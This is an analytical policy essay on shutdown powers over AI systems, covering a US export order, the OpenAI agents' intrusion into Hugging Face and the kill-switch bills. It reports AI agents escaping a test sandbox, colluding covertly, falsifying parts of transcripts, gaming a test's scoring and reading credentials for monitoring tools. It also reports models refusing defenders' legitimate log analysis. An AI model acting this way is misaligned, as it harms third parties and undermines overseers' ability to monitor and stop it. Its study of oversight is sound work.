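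The June order fits this history uncomfortably well. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. An administration official gave Axios a technical reason for the difference, saying no other model surpassed the level Mythos had set. Officials published neither that level nor their measurements, so outsiders could not test the explanation.

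A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated" and that the government had no choice. Sacks said the administration had acted reluctantly. According to IAPP's summary of Politico's reporting, officials felt that Amazon's findings proved there was a national security problem and regarded export controls as a last resort.

Simple revenge is an unlikely explanation for the order. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and at least five other companies also called officials. The White House had been repairing its relations with Anthropic before June. It restricted OpenAI's model soon afterwards and lifted the controls on Anthropic's models within three weeks. Officials may still have given Anthropic less benefit of the doubt than they would have given a company they liked.

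Officials' remarks suggest that personal relations mattered. One official complained to Axios, "They screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking said a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough to resolve the matter if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak. A regulator has good reason to care whether a company takes warnings seriously, but a company cannot prove that its attitude is good enough, and a court could hardly review that judgment.

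In Congress, members of both parties criticised the process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before it paid for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation does not mean more national security.

Kessler has a point about detailed rules, since no one could have written one in advance for a bypass that consisted of asking a model to fix code. Procedural rules would not need such foresight. Congress could let an agency halt a model immediately but require it to show the company its evidence within days, have independent specialists review that evidence, and give reasons for continuing the halt. Amodei had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection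 against political favouritism. On 12 June the company objected to the lack of such a process, not to the power itself.

Unpredictable stops may also make later stops less effective. Alex Stamos, a security specialist who wrote an open letter about the order, said that companies had begun signing backup contracts with foreign suppliers and installing open-weight models on other hardware. Running an open-weight model on its own machines protects a business from a sudden American order, but it also means that neither the developer nor the Commerce Department can switch the model off.

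## The intrusion at Hugging Face: stopping agents whose owner did not know

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face removed them from its servers without knowing whose they were. OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time, but it did not know that its agents were attacking anyone.

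The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. As is usual in tests of hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Many of the agents had tasks they probably could not complete. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. In a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come looking for the answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,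 reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. On either account, the agents had no grievance against Hugging Face, so the company could not have guessed from the motive who was attacking it.

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal OpenAI server intended for other purposes. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions. *The agent was cheating on a test*, by the security company Anzenna, notes that 4,914 of these took place elsewhere before the agents had touched Hugging Face's systems, so Hugging Face had fewer chances to catch them than the total suggests. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers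 and copied four private code repositories.

### The timeline and the four days

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the agents' activity; they let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
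| 9 July | First action that Hugging Face later recovers, on another company's machine |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Last action that Hugging Face recovers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, with the attacker still unknown |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
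| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Reports use "four days" for two different intervals. *SEC536*, a course page from the training company SANS, says the intrusion lasted about four days. That is roughly the length of the whole campaign, whose recovered actions span about four and a half days. The agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half of those days, according to Hugging Face's timeline as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

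The other interval, from Hugging Face's public notice on 16 July to OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, is how long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents in a published description. OpenAI had been unaware for much longer, making the connection seven days after the last recovered action, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face and twelve days after they first reached the internet.

Accounts also differ on when the companies first spoke. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters article by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, puts it at around 20 July. OpenAI later reported that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Both accounts can be right if the Reuters sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's role.

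### Alerts that did not lead to a stop

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They found the agents' message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

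The agents then overloaded one internal server, which failed on 4 July. Responders discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it. They closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed within two days. The leaders handling the incident did not realise that agents were cooperating across supposedly separate tests. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

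OpenAI already had alerts and people to investigate them, but it had no clear rule that an agent escaping its restrictions was reason enough to halt a test, so more sensors alone would not have fixed the problem. It is now writing severity levels for such behaviour and deciding who may pause a test and who may restart it. Perez would call these the questions of trigger and authority.

OpenAI also did not run its software for monitoring models' chain of thought on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, and the next group of agents may write less down.

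The public has an independent account of how the agents behaved, but relies largely on OpenAI's own account of why the company missed the warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the formal starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the records it reviewed date from 7 July or later. Its remit excluded the May incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process.

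Hugging Face had a similar problem with its own alerts. Its AI-based software for sorting security signals correctly detected that several of them together pointed to an attack but, according to Anzenna, failed to rate the alert as serious enough to page the on-call staff. Hugging Face has not said when the alert appeared, so nobody outside the company can tell how much this delayed the response. The agents did much of their work over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system to page someone within minutes on any day.

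### What each party could see and stop

Hugging Face could see its own servers and the traces the agents left there. It closed the route they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model was used in the attack, or whether it was hosted or open-weight.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the work in hours instead of the usual days. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi blames the blocked requests on poor preparation, since Hugging Face had not applied for the programmes that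 give defenders fuller access. A public investigator should arrange this access in advance or keep a capable open model ready.

It is unclear how much Hugging Face's defences did to end the attack. METR found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, and activity fell sharply by the end of the following day. Some agents may have run out of time. Hugging Face could keep the agents out but not switch them off. They kept running at OpenAI, where some spent the following days attacking the company's internal network.

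OpenAI was the only party that could end the agents' runs. It held records of their actions and reasoning, but these did not help until someone had a reason to search them. Reuters' sources said the company often runs several evaluations at once, and that these produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

The agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it to launch much of the attack. Modal could presumably have shut the application down, but its own systems were intact, and neither Modal nor the customer knew what was happening.

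Public authorities learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face told them. Satter and colleagues report that Hugging Face called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI, but they could not establish whether the FBI opened an investigation. At that stage the FBI could have learned only that an unknown AI system had attacked a company. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI hack was just the beginning, Hugging Face warns*, the UK AI Security Institute began studying the agents' behaviour afterwards. The European Commission sent its questions in the autumn.

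OpenAI found its connection to the intrusion at Hugging Face partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own network. While investigating that attack, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) also highlights this detail from OpenAI's public presentation.

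Hugging Face added that its investigators had also found the same storage account, along with the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face may already have had enough evidence to suspect OpenAI, but the published accounts do not say when it found the server's name.

### What OpenAI did with the model

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent that can reach the monitoring system may be able to stop it from detecting activity, so a slow response also puts later responses at risk.

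By 20 July OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family and locked the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and inference for the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another saved version it had since found. Even with full control of its own machines, the company needed ten days from the alert to find and stop every version it has reported.

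OpenAI moved the model's saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys. It did not say that it had deleted the model. GPT-5.6 Sol remained available to customers, with the safeguards in place that OpenAI had turned off for the test. The company also paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

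OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. If someone had applied that rule on 19 July, the tests would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the stored passwords. The rule is right to make staff justify continuing, because harm to another company from a late pause is worse than losing some research time to an unnecessary one. It works only if staff treat the alert as severe, which the on-call staff did not do in June. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the company by task or type of agent, and infrastructure that ends a test if nobody answers an alert.

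### Anthropic's search of 141,000 test runs

Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 test runs that summer. Between 30 July and 9 September it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

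Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which exclude the incident during the British institute's tests.

The search is good evidence for keeping detailed records. Even if all four incidents came from those 141,000 runs, they would be about one run in 35,000, which staff could easily miss by reading samples. Because the company had stored the records, it could search earlier runs once it knew what to look for. But it discovered the break-ins only after the affected organisations had suffered the damage.

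A simple live check for outside connections might have caught these incidents earlier. If a test is supposed to be offline, any successful outside connection is a sign that something is wrong, and software can detect it without judging the model's intentions. OpenAI's tests were harder to check this way because the agents had legitimate access to an internal service that could reach the internet.

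### Finding an agent's owner

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that running AI systems have identifiers. Someone dealing with an agent could use its identifier to look up information about it, much as police use a number plate to find a car's registered keeper. If the agents at Hugging Face had used valid identifiers, the company could have contacted OpenAI on 11 July instead of hearing from OpenAI nine days later.

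An identifier would probably have failed here. OpenAI had not intended these agents to deal with outsiders, so it would have had little reason to register them. The agents also worked through other people's accounts and machines, so an identifier tied to an account would have led Hugging Face to a customer who had done nothing wrong.

OpenAI could instead have added an identifier to all traffic leaving its network, using equipment the agents could not alter. Modal might then have been able to trace the traffic it received to OpenAI, but Hugging Face would have seen only traffic from Modal and would have needed Modal's help to trace the agents further. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but an agent that passes itself off as a person or an ordinary program would still get in. Identifiers are therefore more useful for dealing with well-behaved agents than for catching escaped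 ones.

Incident reporting would have had a better chance. Hugging Face's public notice was a report of sorts, and OpenAI had read it by the next day, but it gave OpenAI little to search for. A confidential report to a public authority could have included the server names, accounts and times that Hugging Face had recovered. The authority could then have asked every major AI developer to check its logs for them.

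That might have identified OpenAI by 17 July, too late to protect Hugging Face but two days before the agents read OpenAI's stored passwords. A duty to report near misses could have helped sooner. If OpenAI had told an authority on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal server, officials would have had an obvious company to call when Hugging Face reported an attack by unknown agents.

Both kinds of report depend on someone recognising an incident. OpenAI's responders saw a security problem on 5 July, but did not understand what the agents' cooperation meant, and might have reported only a faulty server. An operator that is attacking people deliberately will not report itself. It may also ignore the authority's request to search its logs, or give a false answer.

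Requirements to keep logs would support the other two measures, because a report or an identifier is of little use if the records behind it are gone. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but a developer's internal tests fall outside that category. OpenAI's records went back far enough to show that agents had left files on the internal server in April.

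An investigator should also compare an agent's transcript with network records that the agent cannot edit, because agents can falsify parts of their transcripts. METR found small passages that agents had successfully falsified in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents had wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they reached their answers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately used, but METR did not check OpenAI's report, so this remains partly open.

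Hugging Face also benefited from keeping raw data. Its first automated scan found few stolen passwords and keys, because the agents had disguised what they took. Once investigators worked out the disguise, they recovered about four times as many. If Hugging Face had kept only a summary from the first scan, it would have lost most of that evidence.

If the owner destroys its logs or refuses to share them, investigators have to rely on records held by others. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs the agents had left on a third party's machine, before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Requiring cloud providers to keep such records would therefore help even against a hostile operator. The records would lead investigators to the account of the customer who rented the machine or lost control of it, but a criminal can rent under a false name, and an escaped agent can use a stranger's account.

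## Bills that would oblige companies to keep an off switch

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced H.R. 9917. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off switch and would let the government order them to use it. In May, British members of Parliament had proposed a similar power over data centres.

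The Commerce Department had to use export law when it acted against Anthropic in June, because no American AI law allowed an official to halt a running system. Perez calls H.R. 9917 the first American proposal to give a public authority that power.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or API, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year.

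The revenue test may have a flaw. A model that went on sale this June earned nothing last year, so a company might argue that the bill does not yet apply to it. The better reading is that a company already covered because of an older model must also be able to stop its new ones, since the definition of a covered system mentions only computing cost. The bill should make this explicit, because everyone has the least experience with the newest models.

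Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would set the details in rules written within 90 days of enactment.

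Under the US AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would order a shutdown and the company's own staff would carry it out. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would not create a button in a government building or give Homeland Security access to developers' servers. People who know the system would therefore shut it down, and there would be no government remote control for an attacker to steal. But the order would fail if the company refused or could not find every running copy.

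The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Any of these events would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
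- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The loss-of-control trigger has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could cover an agent that deletes one person's email after losing an instruction, as Summer Yue's did, if the underlying model were large enough. Any order would have to be proportionate, so such an incident could not justify shutting down a major model. But companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and with a definition this loose, serious reports could get lost among trivial ones.

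A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. American regulators have often required less verification. Perez notes that when the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete its face-recognition models in 2021, the agency relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them.

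The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The department could subpoena documents and make executives testify under oath, which the EU's AI Office cannot do when it investigates a model.

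Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that just met the revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. A much larger company could keep paying the fines for longer. The department's power to ask the attorney general to sue might matter more in that case, because a judge can order the company to comply.

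Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House in the new Congress.

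### Would the bill have applied in July or June?

The bill's sponsors said it was meant to address both the intrusion at Hugging Face and the case of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The bill's text does not fit either event well.

The bill may not cover the July intrusion, because a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. Broadband Breakfast adds that the test used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill is aimed at systems offered to outsiders.

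The unreleased model is probably the smaller obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, and a company that qualifies through its commercial models may also be responsible for its internal ones. The testing exclusion is harder to overcome, because OpenAI could say that everything the agents did was part of a test. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the agents had left any such environment once they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court could accept either argument.

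If the department's argument succeeded, the intrusion would easily qualify as a loss of control, since the agents were pursuing a goal OpenAI had not intended. An order would still have come too late, because OpenAI was already stopping the agents by the time anyone knew they belonged to it. OpenAI's report would not have been due until 4 August, so the 15-day deadline can help officials learn from an incident like this but not interrupt it.

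The exclusion matters most for the earlier takeover of OpenAI's internal server on 5 July. OpenAI could have called it a testing matter and reported nothing, so no official would have had a chance to question the restart two days later.

Some exclusion is necessary because researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and a company that had to report every instance to Homeland Security might run fewer such experiments. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on reporting serious AI incidents, has a narrower exclusion. The law covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and it exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so deception of its monitors during the test might still have counted under SB 53. Congress could go further and end the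 exclusion whenever a system affects anything outside its test environment.

The bill's triggers fit the June order even worse, because that order rested on a safeguard bypass. Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or caused measurable damage. People had asked it to fix code and it had complied, so it was pursuing their goal. The government might have argued that the model was behaving "contrary to the instruction" of its developer in a high-stakes setting, which is one of the bill's examples of losing control. But Amazon's researchers had found the bypass by testing the model, so the testing exclusion is relevant here too.

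The secretary would therefore probably have had no power to stop Fable 5. This would have prevented a needless shutdown if Amazon's technique was as minor as Anthropic said. But if someone finds a bypass that gives any user real help with attacking a power grid, the secretary could not act until an attack had done enough damage. The bill is written mainly for models that escape control, and it does little to stop people from misusing a model that follows their instructions.

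The bill's procedure would still have been an improvement. Anthropic waited 18 days for the Commerce Department to lift the controls completely, and the department had no deadline to answer. Under the bill, the company would have received a decision within seven days of the order, or could have treated silence as one, and could then have gone to court. The secretary would also have had to explain the order to Congress.

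### The British amendment

The British proposal was an amendment to a cybersecurity bill before Parliament. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it with the support of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, 11 MPs backed it but the government had not endorsed it. Its supporters included Conservative and Labour members.

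UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise important computer systems and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. This trigger is usefully broader than the American one because it covers people who use AI for an attack as well as AI that acts by itself, and because the minister could act on a serious risk without waiting for deaths or a set amount of damage.

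Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line of communication with the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises are the best idea in either proposal, because an untested off switch may not work and staff who have rehearsed a shutdown are more likely to know which copies of a model exist and who can turn them off.

Operators would normally carry out the order, as in the American bill. But if the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the rules, or was about to, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation. The amendment mentions this right only where officials have used their enforcement powers, so an operator that obeyed the order might have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

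The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order. Before a data centre could restart, its operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Anthropic and the US government had to improvise the restart stage in June.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said the power would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The text doesn't support that very well, because it applies to systems made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. It would not cover a company's unreleased model, however dangerous.

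The House of Commons debated the amendment alongside many others on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill evidently went to the House of Lords without it, because Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers there in September. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, he presented the powers as a last resort, and Sobel was planning a separate bill that would in effect halt the development of superintelligent AI.

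Howse (2026) reported on 4 September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were considering powers of their own to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security. In October the government said it would look at ways to identify and report near misses, and asked the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to consider how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

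On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations to follow. Smith's critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Neither account mentions a power to shut anything down.

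If the government's amendment becomes law, Britain could gain a legal right to inspect AI companies before it gains a right to stop them. If the regulations assign the inspections to the AI Security Institute, its staff would no longer have to rely on the companies' consent.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, provides the best evidence on the gap these proposals would fill. He had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents from the database as it stood in May 2026.

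Perez had fixed the questions in advance. The models first assessed whether AI was central to the harm, which ruled out 187 incidents. For the other 1,213, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and assessed whether a stop had been possible. Where the means to stop it did not exist, they assessed whether technology or legal authority was missing. Perez settled disagreements by a set procedure and decided the hardest cases himself.

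In 972 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then went back on patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as stopping the system.

Of the 241 stops, 76 came from companies' own decisions, 58 from government orders, 41 from court orders and 34 from platforms or cloud providers cutting off a system. Only 32 came from built-in technical switches, which are what the phrase "kill switch" usually suggests.

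Somebody could have used an existing stop in 340 of the 972 incidents without one, and did not. In the other 632 a stop was possible but something was missing. Usually it was legal authority (506 incidents), not technology (126). The balance depends heavily on the kind of system and harm:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Share in which legal authority was missing |
|---|---|
| Economic harm | 92% |
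| Harm to society | 90% |
| Harm from information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Physical harm | 20% |
| Systems that did not act autonomously | 87% |
| Systems that assisted a human decision | 58% |
| Agents | 14% |

In the rest of each group, the missing element was technology. For agents, a law that only let officials issue orders would therefore often produce orders that nobody could carry out. This supports the less dramatic half of the American bill, which requires companies to build and maintain a way to stop their systems. But most of the 506 legal gaps concern harms such as deepfakes and biased scoring, which neither the American nor the British proposal is designed to address.

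These results have serious limits. The database contains only what people reported, and a quick stop that prevented any harm may never have made the news. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification in five. He also used a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although reliable screening for such content does not exist either. A different rule would have made technology look more important in the results.

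The figures for agents are the weakest. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as agents, and only six of the 30 cases in which an agent could not technically be stopped involved software agents. The data also end before the summer's break-ins. The study is good evidence that harmful AI systems usually keep running unhindered, but only weak evidence about the systems that worry the legislators behind these bills. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop. In one, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco. In the other, xAI's chatbot Grok kept returning to a political subject despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

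### Stopping duties already in law

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven, from the EU, South Korea, China, Vietnam and California, contain a binding duty or power to stop something. Most provide for stopping a service or a particular use. California's, for example, requires an AI company to revoke a customer's licence if the customer removes the system's ability to label its output as artificial. Only the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law and Vietnam's new AI law provide for stopping an AI system in operation.

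Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. The company that makes the system must build the button, and someone working for the business that uses the system can press it. That business must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority may press the button or order someone else to. National authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn or disabled, but under powers in a different part of the Act that do not refer to the button.

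The Act does not define a safe state. This hardly matters for a machine that sorts applications, but when an agent has sent half of a batch of payments, someone must decide, without guidance from the law, whether to finish the batch, reverse it or leave it half done.

South Korea's rule, in force since 2020, has the opposite weakness. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown if there is imminent danger to life or health, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to activate one that does not exist. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, without a dedicated body, could work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research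 into how to implement the shutdown function, which suggests that the earlier rule left this unresolved.

| Law or proposal | Who must be able to stop the system | Who can order a stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The maker builds the means; the business using the system operates it | No public authority, under this article | "Safe state" has no definition |
| South Korea, Article 60 | Nobody; the government may only recommend a shutdown function | The head of any central agency | The function may not exist |
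| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | Developers and providers, after a serious incident | The responsible state agencies | An incident must come first |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The largest commercial developers | The secretary of homeland security | Tests are excluded; an incident must come first |
| British amendment NC12 (proposed) | Data-centre operators | A minister | Unreleased models are excluded |

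Perez found that no law in force covers the servers, chips or power supply an AI system depends on. The American bill would not cover them either, because it deals with the model and its users. The British amendment would cover the servers and the building, but not accounts and patterns of use, where a small intervention might be enough. A government that adopted both approaches could intervene wherever it would do the least damage.

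Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published their own conditions for delaying or withholding a model, but Perez found nothing in those policies about halting one that is already running. Even a commitment to halt development may not stop it entirely. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model, then in development, had reached its highest level of hacking risk. The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but it continued developing the model.

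### The damage a stop can do

Stopping a machine can be dangerous. An escalator that halts unexpectedly can throw people off their feet. An abrupt shutdown at a chemical plant can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so operators shut the plant down in a planned sequence. An AI agent halted while moving a hospital's patient records could leave two incomplete databases, and staff would have to work out which entries to trust.

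The June order did more ordinary damage by taking away a tool that companies relied on. This harm grows as more services depend on a few models. Closing a whole data centre would be worse, since it could also cut off customers whose work has nothing to do with AI.

The American bill takes some account of this. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be ready to switch their customers to a backup or an earlier model. It should require companies to be ready to do so. Most customers would rather have an earlier model than none, even if it is less capable, and officials will find it easier to order a stop in time if they know customers have an alternative. The backup must not share the fault that prompted the order, so somebody has to test it beforehand.

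Neither proposal specifies the order in which a company should take these steps. That may be right, because a good order depends on the system. But each company could write its own shutdown plan, as chemical plants do, and practise it while the authority observes.

### Objections and replies

The draft of the American bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part in it. These dates do not support the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident.

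Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a more serious objection in the same article. He fears that companies would do only what the law demands, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" and discourage them from competing to be safer.

OpenAI's unclear rules in July and the gaps in the leading developers' policies suggest that competition has not yet produced a high standard, so a legal minimum would raise standards in some respects. But Thierer's warning applies to one weakness in the bill. Homeland Security must check a company's compliance after an emergency order, but the bill requires no drill or inspection beforehand. A company could satisfy the department on paper with a switch it had never tested. British-style exercises would largely answer this objection.

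Thierer also thinks the government would be very unlikely to manage to use such a law to deal quickly with a cyber intrusion. The July case supports his view, since officials would not have known whom to order. This is a good reason to add faster reporting and better tracing to the bill, which mostly lacks them. It is a weaker reason to reject the duty to keep an off switch, because an owner still has to be able to stop its agents once it recognises them as its own.

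His third worry is that officials would misuse the power. The quarrel between Anthropic and the administration shows why a company might fear that. The loss-of-control trigger is vague enough that an unfriendly secretary could abuse it, and the same secretary would decide the company's first appeal while the order stayed in force. Under the bill, freedom-of-information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit, so outsiders would struggle to judge whether an order was justified.

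Defenders of the bill can reply that it would protect companies better than the rougher version of this power the government already has. The June letter needed no defined incident, no report to Congress and no deadline for an answer. But the bill wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from sending another export-control letter, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could keep using the old one. To make the safeguards count, Congress would have to make the new law the only route for emergency orders of this kind, and then widen the triggers enough to cover a truly dangerous bypass.

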